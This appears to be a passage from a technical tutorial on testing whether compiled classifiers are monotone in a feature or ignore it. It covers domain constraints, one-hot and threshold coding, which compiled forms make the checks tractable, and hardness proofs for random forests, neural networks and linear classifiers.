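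To compare rates, we need to know how the features are distributed in each group, and a decision diagram does not contain this information. *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) addresses this type of question for linear classifiers. Its verifier measures several forms of group and causal fairness and can help trace a disparity to particular sets of features.

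The irrelevance check still establishes where a disparity comes from. Let v be an assignment to the unprotected features, and let g(v) be the decision for v, which does not depend on the protected feature if that feature is irrelevant. The rate of positive decisions in a group is then

Σᵥ Pr(v | group) × g(v).

Since g is the same for every group, any difference in rates must come from differences in the unprotected features. A model that passes the check doesn't apply separate rules to different groups, but someone still has to judge whether the features that produce the difference in rates are legitimate grounds for a decision.

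We can also run the check on a suspected proxy by treating it as protected. Darwiche and Hirth list zip code with gender and ethnicity as examples of protected features. This works for proxies we can identify. But several features may together reveal a great deal about a person's group even if each reveals little, and protecting all of them could leave the classifier with almost nothing to use.

### Instances that cannot occur

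Both checks consider every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose that only employees can have a salary and only the self-employed can have business profits. The lender's function fails monotonicity in A when B = 0 and C = 1, but no employee can have C = 1 under this rule, so the failure cannot occur between two possible applicants.

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, handle such cases by treating a classifier as a partial function, defined only on possible instances. A formula κ, called the constraint, specifies which instances are possible. It might state that every pregnant patient is a woman or that students must take one course before another.

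Constraints can shorten PI-explanations. For example, one decision tree, trained on data from 6,945 patients, predicts recovery from a head injury. Without the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one age group, one patient's only PI-explanation has four conditions, including that the patient is not in the sixth age group and not in the seventh. With the constraint, the single condition that the patient is in the first age group can replace those two.

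Gorji and Rubin prove that the PI-explanations of a positive decision under a constraint κ are the ordinary PI-explanations of the function "κ implies f", which treats every impossible instance as positive. Testing monotonicity on this function can give wrong answers. Suppose P is 1 for pregnant patients, S is 1 for women, and κ states that P implies S. A classifier that is always negative is monotone. But when P = 1, "κ implies f" is positive at the impossible value S = 0 and negative at S = 1, so the test wrongly finds a violation. Treating impossible instances as negative fails in a similar way. With a classifier that is always positive, raising P for a man appears to turn a positive decision negative.

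A correct test compares two instances only if both are possible. The classifier is monotone in X under κ if

κ|x̄ and κ|x and f|x̄ together entail f|x.

Similarly, X is irrelevant under κ if f|x̄ and f|x agree wherever κ|x̄ and κ|x are both true. If the OBDDs for κ and f have K and N nodes and use the same feature order, following all the conditioned diagrams at once takes time proportional to at most K²N². Checking whether a feature labels any node in the original diagram is no longer enough to determine irrelevance, because the feature may affect the classification of only impossible instances.

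For the lender, A passes both tests. Both values of A are possible only when B and C are 0, and then the decision is negative either way. On the possible instances, the function equals "B or C", so the lender could drop A without changing any decision.

This conclusion depends on the constraint being true. Gorji and Rubin assume that excluded instances never appear in any data. If some employees have a side business, or a clerk ticks the wrong box, the lender's classifier can receive an excluded instance, and the original violation can then occur in practice. When a classifier passes only because of a constraint, the counterexample found without it shows which inputs the system should reject or send to a person.

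### One-hot coding

The way we represent data also creates constraints. Programmers often convert a variable with m values into binary features by one-hot coding, which gives each value its own feature and sets exactly one of them to 1. The OBDD for this constraint needs only 2m − 1 test nodes per variable, but the constraint excludes most of the input space. In Gorji and Rubin's head-injury example, five variables have between three and seven values each, and six are binary. One-hot coding turns them into 31 binary features with about 2.1 billion combinations, of which only 161,280 are possible. An influence calculated over all combinations would mostly describe patients who cannot exist.

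Adding the constraint makes the test results misleading for one-hot bits. Changing one bit of a valid one-hot code makes it invalid, with either no 1s or two, so no two possible instances differ in just one of these bits. The constrained tests therefore have nothing to compare, and every bit passes both of them, whatever the classifier does.

Suppose a lender codes region with three bits, for north, south and west, and approves only applicants from the north. Each bit passes as irrelevant, although the region determines every decision. The result is true in a narrow sense, since the lender could drop any one bit and recover it from the other two, but dropping all three would lose the region. Individually irrelevant features are sure to be irrelevant together only when the intermediate instances, reached by changing one feature at a time, are possible.

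This mistake could be serious for protected features. If we code ethnicity this way and test each bit under the constraint, every classifier passes, including one that decides by ethnicity alone. Darwiche and Hirth's definition of a biased decision avoids the problem if we mark all the bits as protected and consider only valid codes, because it allows several protected features to change at once.

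We can check whether a pass is meaningful by counting the contexts in which both values of the tested feature are possible, the instances that satisfy "κ|x̄ and κ|x". If the count is zero, a pass gives no information about the classifier's use of that feature. A very small count is also a warning, because the verdict then depends on very few comparisons.

Testing the original variable solves this problem. For each value i, let f|vᵢ be the function f with bit i set to 1 and the variable's other bits set to 0. The variable is irrelevant if f|v₁, f|v₂, …, f|vₘ are all the same function. In the lender's case, f|v₁ is the constant 1 and the other two are the constant 0, so region is relevant. If the values have a meaningful order, the classifier is monotone in the variable when each f|vᵢ entails f|vᵢ₊₁.

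Comparing neighbouring values may not be enough if another constraint links the variable to other features. Suppose some applicants can have a low or a high income but never a medium one. Comparing low with medium and medium with high would not cover these applicants, so we would miss a decision that changes from positive at low income to negative at high income. We must then compare every pair of values, each in the contexts where both are possible.

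### Numbers and thresholds

A compiled classifier usually represents a numeric feature, such as income, as a series of ranges. One-hot coding gives each range its own bit, while threshold coding uses one bit per boundary and sets it to 1 if the number is at or above that boundary.

| Income | One-hot code | Threshold code ($30,000, $60,000, $90,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 1000 | 000 |
| $30,000 to $59,999 | 0100 | 100 |
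| $60,000 to $89,999 | 0010 | 110 |
| $90,000 or more | 0001 | 111 |

Unlike a one-hot bit, a threshold bit can change by itself when all the bits before it are 1 and all those after it are 0. Testing a single bit under the constraint then compares the two income ranges on either side of its boundary. If all three bits pass the monotonicity test, the classifier is monotone in income, and if all three pass the irrelevance test, income is irrelevant. Both conclusions hold as long as no other constraint restricts which incomes can occur with the other features.

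Without the constraint, threshold coding can cause false alarms in the irrelevance test as well as in the monotonicity test. If income is coded with only the first two bits, M (at least $30,000) and H (at least $60,000), a classifier that computes "M or not H" approves all three valid codes. Income is therefore irrelevant, but a label scan counts both bits as relevant.

The classifier determines how far a test result for income ranges applies to exact incomes. A decision tree or random forest compares income only with fixed boundaries. If the ranges are split at all of these boundaries, every income within a range leads to the same decision, so the result holds for every possible income. A neuron that multiplies income by a weight, however, can change its decision anywhere within a range. Replacing income with ranges then produces a different classifier, and testing that classifier's diagram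 can miss a violation between two incomes in the same range.

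## Which compiled forms allow the checks to run fast?

Both checks are fast on an OBDD, meaning they take time polynomial in the size of the compiled classifier, not counting compilation. The monotonicity test requires fast conditioning and entailment, and the irrelevance test requires fast conditioning and equivalence (checking that two functions are the same). OBDDs support all three operations in polynomial time, but other logical forms may not.

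In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) worked out which of these operations take polynomial time in more than a dozen logical forms, and compared how compact the forms are. They recommend choosing the most compact form that supports every operation an application needs. Conditioning is polynomial in every form on their map, so for our two checks the choice depends on equivalence and entailment. Entailment is the stronger requirement, because two functions are equivalent exactly when each entails the other.

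### The forms and their verdicts

Each form below is either a circuit of and-gates and or-gates with negation only at the inputs, or a diagram that we can easily rewrite as such a circuit. The forms differ in their restrictions.

- **CNF** (conjunctive normal form) is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of features and negated features.
- **DNF** (disjunctive normal form) is an "or" of terms, each of which is an "and" of features and negated features.
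- **DNNF** (decomposable negation normal form) is a circuit in which the inputs of an and-gate never share a feature.
- **d-DNNF** is a DNNF that is also deterministic, so at most one input of an or-gate can be true at a time.
- **Structured d-DNNF** also requires all and-gates to divide the features according to one fixed tree, called a vtree.
- **SDD** is a structured d-DNNF in which each or-gate chooses between conditions on one group of features, exactly one of which always holds.
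- **FBDD** (free binary decision diagram) is a graph of yes/no tests in which no path tests a feature twice, but different paths can use different orders.
- **OBDD** is an FBDD with the same feature order on every path.

In the table, "hard" means that a polynomial-time test would imply P = NP.

| Form | Irrelevance | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| OBDD | polynomial | polynomial |
| SDD | polynomial | polynomial |
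| Structured d-DNNF | polynomial | polynomial |
| FBDD | randomised polynomial, deterministic open | hard |
| d-DNNF | randomised polynomial, deterministic open | hard |
| DNNF | hard | hard |
| DNF | hard | hard |
| CNF | hard | hard |

Darwiche and Marquis found that entailment between two OBDDs can be checked in polynomial time only if both use the same feature order. Our checks always meet this condition, because we get f|x̄ and f|x by conditioning the same diagram. Likewise, the two functions share a vtree when we condition an SDD or a structured d-DNNF.

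### From the checks back to the operations

A form without fast entailment might still allow a fast monotonicity test by some other route. To see why this does not happen for the forms in the table, take two functions g and h that do not mention X, and let

f = if X then g else h.

The function f becomes g when X is set to 1 and h when X is set to 0. So f is monotone in X exactly when h entails g, and X is irrelevant exactly when g and h are equivalent. Any algorithm that tests monotonicity can therefore test entailment, and any algorithm that tests irrelevance can test equivalence.

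The argument works only if the form can express f in little more than the combined size of g and h. For two FBDDs, we add one node that tests X. For two DNNFs or d-DNNFs, we write (X and g) or (X̄ and h), which keeps the and-gates decomposable and adds an or-gate whose inputs cannot both be true. For CNF, we add X̄ to every clause of g and X to every clause of h. For DNF, we add X to every term of g and X̄ to every term of h.

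Simple choices of g and h settle whether the checks run fast on CNF and DNF. Let φ be a CNF formula that does not mention X. If f is "X and φ", then f|x̄ is always false and f|x is φ, so X is irrelevant exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. If f is "X̄ and φ", then f is monotone in X exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Either check could therefore be used to decide satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

For a DNF formula ψ, X is irrelevant to "X or ψ" exactly when ψ is true on every instance, and "X̄ or ψ" is monotone in X under the same condition. Deciding whether ψ is true on every instance is as hard as deciding whether a CNF formula is unsatisfiable, because the negation of a DNF is a CNF. The result in the DNNF row follows because a DNF is also a DNNF once we remove any terms that contradict themselves.

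### Why monotonicity is hard on FBDDs

Losing the fixed feature order is enough to make monotonicity hard. Take any CNF formula and give every occurrence of a feature its own copy. We can then build two small OBDDs:

- p checks that every clause is satisfied. The clauses no longer share features, so p can work through them one at a time, with one node per copy.
- q checks that all copies of the same feature have the same value. It tests the copies feature by feature, with fewer than two nodes per copy.

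The original formula is satisfiable exactly when some instance satisfies both p and q, which means that p does not entail "not q". We get a diagram for "not q" by swapping the sinks of q. We then add a root node that tests X, with its 0-edge leading to p and its 1-edge leading to "not q". No path tests a feature twice, so the result is an FBDD. It is monotone in X exactly when p entails "not q", that is, when the original formula is unsatisfiable.

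For example, suppose the formula is (A or B) and (Ā or B̄). With separate copies, p checks (A₁ or B₁) and (Ā₂ or B̄₂), and q checks that A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂. Both are true when the copies of A are 1 and the copies of B are 0. On this assignment, changing X from 0 to 1 turns a positive decision negative, so the FBDD is not monotone in X.

Irrelevance is easy to test on the same diagram. X is irrelevant if p and "not q" are the same function, and *The Language of Search* (Huang and Darwiche, 2007) cites a polynomial-time equivalence test for OBDDs that works even when their feature orders differ. In an arbitrary FBDD, however, f|x̄ and f|x need not have a fixed feature order. Since every FBDD is easy to rewrite as a d-DNNF, testing monotonicity is also hard on d-DNNFs.

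### Testing equivalence with random numbers

For FBDDs and d-DNNFs in general, we can still test equivalence quickly if we accept a small chance of error. Darwiche and Marquis credit the method for FBDDs to Blum, Chandra and Wegman (1980) and the one for d-DNNFs to Darwiche and Huang (2002). It treats each function as a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point:

1. Choose a random number r for each feature from a large range.
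2. Give the feature the value r and its negation the value 1 − r. Multiply at and-gates and add at or-gates.
3. Compare the results for the two functions.

At a test node of an FBDD, where the branches have values v₀ and v₁, the second step gives (1 − r)v₀ + rv₁.

The result is a sum with one product for each positive instance. Decomposability ensures that no feature's number is multiplied by itself, and determinism ensures that no instance is counted twice. The polynomial therefore depends only on the function, so circuits for the same function always give the same result, while different functions have different polynomials. If each of the n features is assigned a random number from S possible values, two different polynomials agree with probability at most n/S. Calculating modulo a prime of at least S keeps the numbers small.

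Take the exam E in the admissions classifier. When E is 0, the function is "W and G", with polynomial W·G. When E is 1, an applicant needs two of W, F and G, and the polynomial is

W·G + F·(W + G − 2·W·G).

At W = 2, F = 3 and G = 5, the first polynomial is 10 and the second is −29, so the exam is relevant. Choosing F = 0 would have made them equal and hidden the difference.

Different results prove that the feature is relevant, while equal results leave a small chance that it is still relevant. For 100 features and a billion possible values, this chance is at most one in ten million, and a second independent run reduces it to at most one in 10¹⁴. If the results differ, we can look for a counterexample by fixing the remaining features one at a time, each to a value for which the results still differ. We can then confirm the counterexample by running the classifier on the final pair of instances.

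The method does not extend to monotonicity. Entailment is a kind of equivalence, since g entails h exactly when "g and h" is the same function as g. But testing this equivalence requires a d-DNNF for "g and h", and no polynomial-time algorithm can always build one unless P = NP. If g and h are structured d-DNNFs with the same vtree, we can build it in polynomial time. We can then count the positive instances of "g and h" and of g, and g entails h exactly when the counts are equal. Each count takes one pass through the circuit, because it is the same calculation with every r set to 1/2 and the result multiplied by 2ⁿ.

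We can also use counting to test deterministically whether X is irrelevant to a classifier compiled into a d-DNNF, if we already know that the classifier is monotone in X. In that case, f|x̄ and f|x are the same function exactly when they have equally many positive instances. The test works for any unate classifier, such as naive Bayes, even if we do not know each feature's direction.

### Is deterministic equivalence still open?

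In 2002, Darwiche and Marquis knew of no deterministic polynomial-time equivalence test for d-DNNFs and had no proof that the problem is hard. They thought such a test unlikely, because researchers had studied the problem intensively for FBDDs without finding one. *Trading inference effort versus size in CNF Knowledge Compilation* (2013) reproduced their table with a question mark still in the entry for this problem, and Van den Broeck and Darwiche's *On the Role of Canonicity in Knowledge Compilation* (2015) also marked it with a question mark. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) still relied on Darwiche and Huang's test. The problem appears to remain open.

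It would be surprising if equivalence of d-DNNFs were coNP-hard, because the randomised test would then give every problem in NP a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, which few complexity theorists expect. The open question makes little practical difference to a user who accepts a tiny probability of error.

### Keeping SDDs canonical

An SDD divides the features into two groups and represents a function by a list of cases. Each case pairs a condition on the first group with a function of the second, and exactly one condition holds for any instance. The SDD then divides the conditions and functions in the same way, following the vtree. Van den Broeck and Darwiche illustrate this with

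(A and B) or (B and C) or (C and D).

With the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, there are three cases:

| Condition on A and B | Remaining function of C and D |
|---|---|
| A and B | always true |
| Ā and B | C |
| B̄ | C and D |

We could also split the last case into "A and B̄" and "Ā and B̄", each followed by "C and D". An SDD is compressed if it merges all such cases, so that no two cases in a list have the same remaining function. If we also remove trivial divisions, every function has exactly one compressed SDD for a given vtree. Because this form is canonical, we can check whether two functions are equivalent in constant time by comparing their SDDs, as with reduced OBDDs.

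But merging can make an SDD much larger. Suppose a function of m pairs of features (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) finds the first i for which Yᵢ is 1 and returns Xᵢ, or returns 0 if every Y is 0. Van den Broeck and Darwiche give a vtree for which an uncompressed SDD of this function has size O(m²), but the canonical SDD has size at least proportional to 2ᵐ. At 30 pairs, 2ᵐ is about a billion. They also prove that conditioning a canonical SDD on a single feature can make it exponentially larger if the result must also be canonical.

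A variant of the same function, with added features T and Z₁ to Zₘ, shows how this happens. It again finds the first i for which Yᵢ is 1. If Xᵢ is 1, it computes "T or Zᵢ"; if Xᵢ is 0, it computes "T̄ and Zᵢ". If every Y is 0, it computes T̄. These 2m + 1 cases all have different remaining functions, so none are merged and the canonical SDD is small. Setting T to 1 makes m of the remaining functions always true and the other m + 1 always false. A canonical SDD has to merge the cases in each group, and merging them produces the original function, which needs exponential size.

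The table's results for SDDs still hold because we can leave the conditioned diagrams uncompressed, and uncompressed SDDs support conditioning, equivalence and entailment in polynomial time. But software that automatically compresses every result may take exponential time on the same monotonicity test.

If the SDD is already canonical, we can test whether X is irrelevant without conditioning, by scanning the diagram for X as we would in a reduced OBDD. In a canonical SDD, two assignments to the first group satisfy the same condition exactly when they leave the same function of the second group. If X is irrelevant, changing it cannot affect which function remains, so neither the conditions nor the remaining functions depend on X. The same argument applies at every lower level, so X does not appear anywhere in the diagram.

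Compression usually helps when building an SDD, despite the worst case. In a preprint of the same work, *On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation* (2014), Van den Broeck and Darwiche compiled 30 benchmark circuits with and without compression, using a fixed balanced vtree. The compressed SDD was smaller for all 20 circuits that compiled both ways. For cm138a, the size was 890 with compression and 9,201,336 without. The other ten circuits have no result without compression; according to the preprint, such runs often exhausted the 4 GB of memory. Canonical diagrams help because the software can recognise when it has already combined the same two functions, even if it built them differently.

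Tree decision diagrams, a newer form, avoid the conflict between canonicity and fast operations. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces them as a type of structured d-DNNF that includes OBDDs as a special case. For a fixed vtree, each function has a unique smallest diagram, which an efficient algorithm can find. Conditioning, counting and combining two diagrams all take polynomial time, so both of our checks do too. The paper compiles logical formulas and circuits rather than trained classifiers, so how well classifiers fit this form is still unknown.

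### Circuits with intermediate variables

The compiled forms so far have contained only variables for the features. Many encodings of classifiers also contain variables for intermediate results, such as the vote of each tree in a random forest. *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for testing such encodings.

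One example is a forest of three trees that assigns the labels grapefruit, banana and apple based on whether a fruit is sweet, green and round. A fruit receives a label if at least two trees vote for that label. The encoding has three feature variables, three label variables and nine vote variables. The forest labels a fruit as a banana exactly when it is not round, so whether the fruit is green is irrelevant to this label. But if we set the banana variable to 1, the encoding gives different formulas for green and non-green fruit, because the colour changes some of the votes.

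To remove the extra variables, we use an operation called forgetting. Forgetting Z in a formula Σ gives "Σ|z̄ or Σ|z", which is true whenever some value of Z makes Σ true. Audemard, Koriche and Marquis set the variable for the chosen label to 1, forget all variables except the features, and apply the usual checks to what remains. Both checks are therefore polynomial if the form supports these operations:

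| Check | Sufficient operations |
|---|---|
| Irrelevance | conditioning, forgetting and equivalence |
| Monotonicity | conditioning, forgetting and entailment |

Neither DNNF nor d-DNNF supports all the operations that either check needs. DNNF supports forgetting any number of variables in polynomial time, but testing equivalence and entailment is hard. With d-DNNF, forgetting is also a problem, because forgetting Z produces Σ|z̄ ∨ Σ|z, and both disjuncts may be true at once, which would break determinism.

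The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper gives an exception that matters for classifiers. A Decision-DNNF, which is a d-DNNF in which every or-gate tests a single variable, does not in general support forgetting in polynomial time. But a classifier's features determine all its votes and labels, so each of these intermediate variables has at most one possible value for any instance. We can therefore replace each test of an intermediate variable with an ordinary or-gate without losing determinism. If the circuit also follows a vtree, the result is a structured d-DNNF, and both checks run in polynomial time.

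The circuits of Zhang and Darwiche have no intermediate variables and are probably structured d-DNNFs before their final negation. If so, we can run both checks at that stage, then reverse the direction of any monotonicity we find, since negation flips it.

### Smaller forms and lost checks

Each restriction that makes a check easier can also make the compiled classifier larger. Darwiche and Marquis order the main forms from most to least compact as DNNF, d-DNNF, FBDD and OBDD. A function that is small in one form is also small in every form earlier in the list, but the reverse isn't always true. Their proof that DNNF is more compact than d-DNNF relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory, but *On Compiling DNNFs without Determinism* (2017) cites a later proof that the gap can be exponential. The same paper notes that existing compilers still produced deterministic circuits, which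 is unnecessary work for applications that need only decomposability. Determinism is worth the extra work for our checks, because without it even testing irrelevance is hard.

SDDs support both checks and can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, as *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (Bova, 2016) shows. But *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (Beame and Liew, 2015) gives simple functions for which an SDD must be exponentially larger than an FBDD. A classifier that computes such a function might compile easily into an FBDD, where we could test irrelevance with a randomized algorithm, but be too large in every form in the table that allows a polynomial-time monotonicity check.

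A form can also be both large and hard to check. A CNF formula for whether an odd number of n features are 1 needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, while an OBDD needs only 2n − 1 test nodes. DNF is less compact than DNNF, but Darwiche and Marquis found that it supports no queries in polynomial time that DNNF doesn't. Compiling to CNF is easy mainly because the compiler can introduce intermediate variables, and forgetting these variables is hard in CNF.

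Decision trees can also grow very large because they don't merge nodes. In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, de Colnet and Marquis use a majority vote over the features to show that some small random forests have no equivalent decision tree of polynomial size. For 21 features, a decision tree needs 705,431 test nodes because it treats every sequence of votes separately. An OBDD needs only 121 because it merges sequences that reach the same tally.

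The best form also depends on whether we want to explain single decisions or check the whole classifier. According to Darwiche, given a CNF of a decision's class, we can compute in linear time the complete reason for the decision, which combines all its PI-explanations. A CNF can therefore be a good choice for explaining why one applicant was rejected, although both checks on the whole classifier are computationally hard with it.

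If a classifier compiles into a d-DNNF but not into a structured one, we can still sometimes disprove monotonicity by counting positive instances. If f|x̄ has more of them than f|x, some instance must change from positive to negative when X rises. The reverse result does not prove monotonicity, because the counts measure only the net effect of X.

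## How hard are the checks on models that have not been compiled?

If a classifier runs in polynomial time, we can verify a violation quickly by running the classifier on two instances that differ in one feature. The checks therefore belong to coNP, the class of yes/no questions whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be verified in polynomial time. The hardest questions in this class, called coNP-complete, can't be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP.

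Audemard and colleagues examined seven families of classifiers with binary features. Both checks take polynomial time for decision trees but are NP-hard for the other six families. The same split holds for all nine questions they considered, including counting the positive instances and finding one PI-explanation. Linear classifiers and Bayesian networks were not among the seven families, but other results cover them.

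| Model | Irrelevance | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear classifier, including naive Bayes | hard | usually clear from the sign of the weight |
| DNF formula, decision list, random forest, boosted trees, multilayer perceptron, binarized network | hard | hard |
| General Bayesian network | harder still | harder still |

### Comparing the leaves of a decision tree

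Audemard and colleagues derive the result for decision trees from the operations that trees support. Bassan and colleagues test irrelevance more directly, by comparing pairs of leaves, and their method extends easily to monotonicity.

The path to each leaf is a list of conditions, such as A = 1 and B = 0. Two paths conflict on a feature if one requires the value 0 and the other requires 1. Any two leaves conflict on at least one feature, namely the one at the node where their paths separate. We can run both checks for all features at once:

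1. Go through every pair of one positive leaf and one negative leaf.
2. Skip the pair if the paths conflict on more than one feature.
3. Otherwise, mark the single feature on which they conflict as relevant. If the positive leaf requires the value 0, the classifier is not monotone in that feature.

To see why this works, suppose that two instances differ only in X and receive different decisions. They reach different leaves, so their paths must conflict, and they can conflict only on X. Conversely, if two paths lead to different decisions and conflict only on X, we can choose values for the other features that satisfy both paths. Changing X then switches between the paths, which gives two instances that differ only in X and receive different decisions.

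The lender's function, (A and B) or (Ā and C), can be written as a decision tree with A at the root. The tree has two positive and two negative leaves, so there are four pairs of one positive and one negative leaf.

| Positive leaf | Negative leaf | Conflict | Effect of raising the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, C = 1 | A = 0, C = 0 | C | negative to positive |
| A = 0, C = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 | A | positive to negative |
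| A = 1, B = 1 | A = 0, C = 0 | A | negative to positive |
| A = 1, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 | B | negative to positive |

All three features are relevant, and the function is monotone in B and C but not in A. The row that shows the violation also gives the counterexample, B = 0 and C = 1.

A tree with L leaves has at most L²/4 pairs of leaves with opposite classes, so a tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 250,000 comparisons. Checking whether a feature appears in the tree would not be enough to establish its relevance, because a decision tree, like an unreduced OBDD, may test an irrelevant feature.

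The method also works for numeric features, where each leaf covers a range of values for every feature. Two leaves conflict on a feature if their ranges do not overlap. If a positive and a negative leaf conflict only on income, and the positive leaf has the lower income range, the classifier violates monotonicity.

Bassan and colleagues state their result for FBDDs, in which branches can merge. But their algorithm treats each leaf as the end of one path, and when branches merge, exponentially many paths can end at the same leaf. The result therefore holds for trees, but it does not settle whether FBDDs in general have a deterministic polynomial-time test.

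### Hiding a formula in a random forest

The hardness results for the other families use the same two reductions from satisfiability as those for CNF. For a CNF formula α that does not contain x, the feature x is irrelevant to "α and x" exactly when α is unsatisfiable, and "α and x̄" is monotone in x under the same condition.

It remains to show that each family can express any CNF formula compactly. For a random forest, Audemard and colleagues turn each of the k clauses into a small decision tree that votes 1 when the clause is true. The tree tests the clause's features one at a time and stops as soon as one makes the clause true. Audemard and colleagues also add k − 1 trees that always vote 0. The forest has 2k − 1 trees and needs k votes for a positive decision, so every clause tree must vote 1.

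The forest for "α and x", where α = (A or B) and (Ā or B̄), has five trees: one for each clause, one for x, and two that always vote 0. A positive decision needs three votes. When A = 1 and B = 0, both clause trees vote 1, so the decision depends on x. If we replace the tree for x with a tree for x̄, raising x from 0 to 1 removes the third vote, so the forest is not monotone.

Adding the clauses (A or B̄) and (Ā or B) increases the forest for "α and x" to nine trees, so it needs five votes. Each of the four assignments to A and B makes exactly one of the four clauses false, so the forest never receives more than four votes. It therefore always outputs 0, and x is irrelevant. With two features we can check all four assignments, but 200 features have too many to check, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

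Limiting the depth of the trees does not help much. Satisfiability is already NP-complete when every clause has three features, so trees of depth three are enough to make both checks hard. Depth two is also enough, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some assignment satisfies at least t of m clauses with two features each. We can build a forest with one tree per clause, m identical trees that vote for x, and 2t − 1 constant-0 trees. A positive decision needs m + t votes. The clause trees can supply at most m, so the forest also needs the m votes for x, and then at least t clauses must be true. Therefore x is relevant exactly when some assignment satisfies at least t clauses. Replacing x with x̄ in the m identical trees gives the same hardness result for monotonicity. The forests that Ji and Darwiche compiled had trees of depth up to four, so their depth alone does not guarantee that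 they are easy to check.

### The other hard families

Boosted trees also decide by voting, but each tree has its own weight. A random forest is the special case where all the weights are equal, so the checks are at least as hard for boosted trees as for random forests.

A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. We can express a CNF formula as a decision list by writing one rule per clause that returns 0 when the clause is false, followed by a final rule that returns 1. For example, the clause (A or B̄) becomes "if A = 0 and B = 1, return 0".

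For decision lists, both checks take polynomial time if each rule has at most two conditions, but they are hard if rules can have three, because satisfiability with three features per clause is hard. To look for a violation of monotonicity in X with at most two conditions per rule, we pick a rule that returns 1 and another that returns 0. We then check whether some assignment to the other features makes the rule that returns 1 settle the decision when X = 0 and the rule that returns 0 settle it when X = 1. For each chosen rule, all its conditions must hold at the corresponding value of X, and at least one condition of every earlier rule must fail. These requirements form a CNF formula with at most two features per clause, and satisfiability is easy for such formulas. We repeat this for every such pair of rules. Audemard and colleagues point out that decision lists with any fixed limit on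 the number of conditions per rule can be learned efficiently, so a family of classifiers can be easy to learn but hard to check.

For a multilayer perceptron (a neural network with at least one hidden layer), Audemard and colleagues use one hidden neuron per clause. Its weights are 1 for features that appear without negation in the clause, −1 for negated features, and 0 for all others. For the clause (A or B̄), the neuron outputs 1 when A − B ≥ 0, which fails only for A = 0 and B = 1. The output neuron outputs 1 only when all hidden neurons do. One hidden layer and the weights −1, 0 and 1 are therefore enough to make both checks hard.

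Binarized networks have only the weights −1 and 1, so no input to a neuron can have weight 0. The hardness proof instead feeds every feature into the network twice. When a neuron should not depend on a feature, the two copies get opposite weights and cancel out. The proof therefore applies when both copies change together, but does not directly cover a check that changes only one.

DNF formulas are hard too, because they are the negations of CNF formulas.

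These proofs concern the worst case. They show that no algorithm handles every random forest quickly unless P = NP, but a forest trained on loan data may look nothing like one built from a difficult formula. Audemard and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that each of their seven families can represent every function of n binary features, while the classifiers people train in practice usually come from much smaller classes. They recommend studying those classes separately.

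### Linear classifiers and dummy players

A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and makes a positive decision if the total reaches a threshold. The sign of a weight gives the direction of its feature's effect, so a positive weight shows, without any computation, that the classifier is monotone in that feature.

If a feature's weight is negative, raising the feature lowers the total, so any change of decision goes from positive to negative. So the classifier is monotone in the feature only if the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it never changes a decision. If we expected the feature to count against an applicant, as with missed payments, the negative sign confirms this immediately. But if we expected it to help, we have to test irrelevance to find out whether monotonicity is violated.

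Testing irrelevance is much harder than reading a sign. Consider the classifier

5a + 5b + c ≥ 10.

The features a and b together contribute 0, 5 or 10. Adding 1 gives 1, 6 or 11, which never raises the total from below 10 to 10 or more. So c never matters, although its weight is positive. It still wouldn't matter with a weight of 4, because a and b would have to contribute between 6 and 9 for c to make a difference. With a weight of 5, any two of the three features would be enough to reach 10, and c would matter exactly as much as a and b.

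The same question arises in weighted voting games, where each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A dummy player is one who never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg was a dummy player when the Council of the European Economic Community voted on proposals from the Commission. It had one of 17 votes, and a proposal needed 12. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, but each had two or four, so their total was always even.

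In general, a feature with positive weight w is relevant exactly when the other features can produce a total s with

T − w ≤ s < T,

where T is the threshold. For a negative weight, the condition is T ≤ s < T + |w|. Finding such a total is closely related to the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of positive integers add up to a target. Subset sum is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that irrelevance is coNP-complete for perceptrons, which are single neurons with a yes/no output and therefore linear classifiers.

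The reduction uses the given integers as weights, adds a feature with weight 1/2 and sets the threshold a quarter above the target. For the integers 3, 5 and 8 with a target of 10, the threshold is 10.25, so the added feature matters only if the others total from 9.75 up to 10.25. The only whole number in that range is 10, which is not one of the possible totals (0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16), so the added feature is irrelevant. With a target of 11, it would be relevant, because 3 + 8 = 11.

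Naive Bayes classifiers multiply odds instead of adding weights, but this does not make it easier to test whether a feature is irrelevant. Deciding whether some subset of a list of integers multiplies to a given target is also NP-complete, and a similar reduction applies.

### Small integer weights

If the weights are small integers, we can test irrelevance quickly with dynamic programming. We keep a list of the totals that the other features can produce. The list starts with 0, and for each feature we add its weight to every total in the list and keep both the old and new totals. To test c in the example above, we start with {0}, which becomes {0, 5} after a and {0, 5, 10} after b. Feature c would matter only if the list contained 9, so it is irrelevant. To test a, we get {0, 5} after b and {0, 1, 5, 6} after c. Feature a matters because the list contains 5 and 6, which are in the required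 range of 5 to 9.

Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights. There are at most W + 1 different totals, so testing one feature takes O(nW) time. For 256 features with integer weights between −1,000 and 1,000, this is at most about 65 million steps per feature. The OBDD construction of Shi and colleagues uses the same idea, merging partial instances that have the same total.

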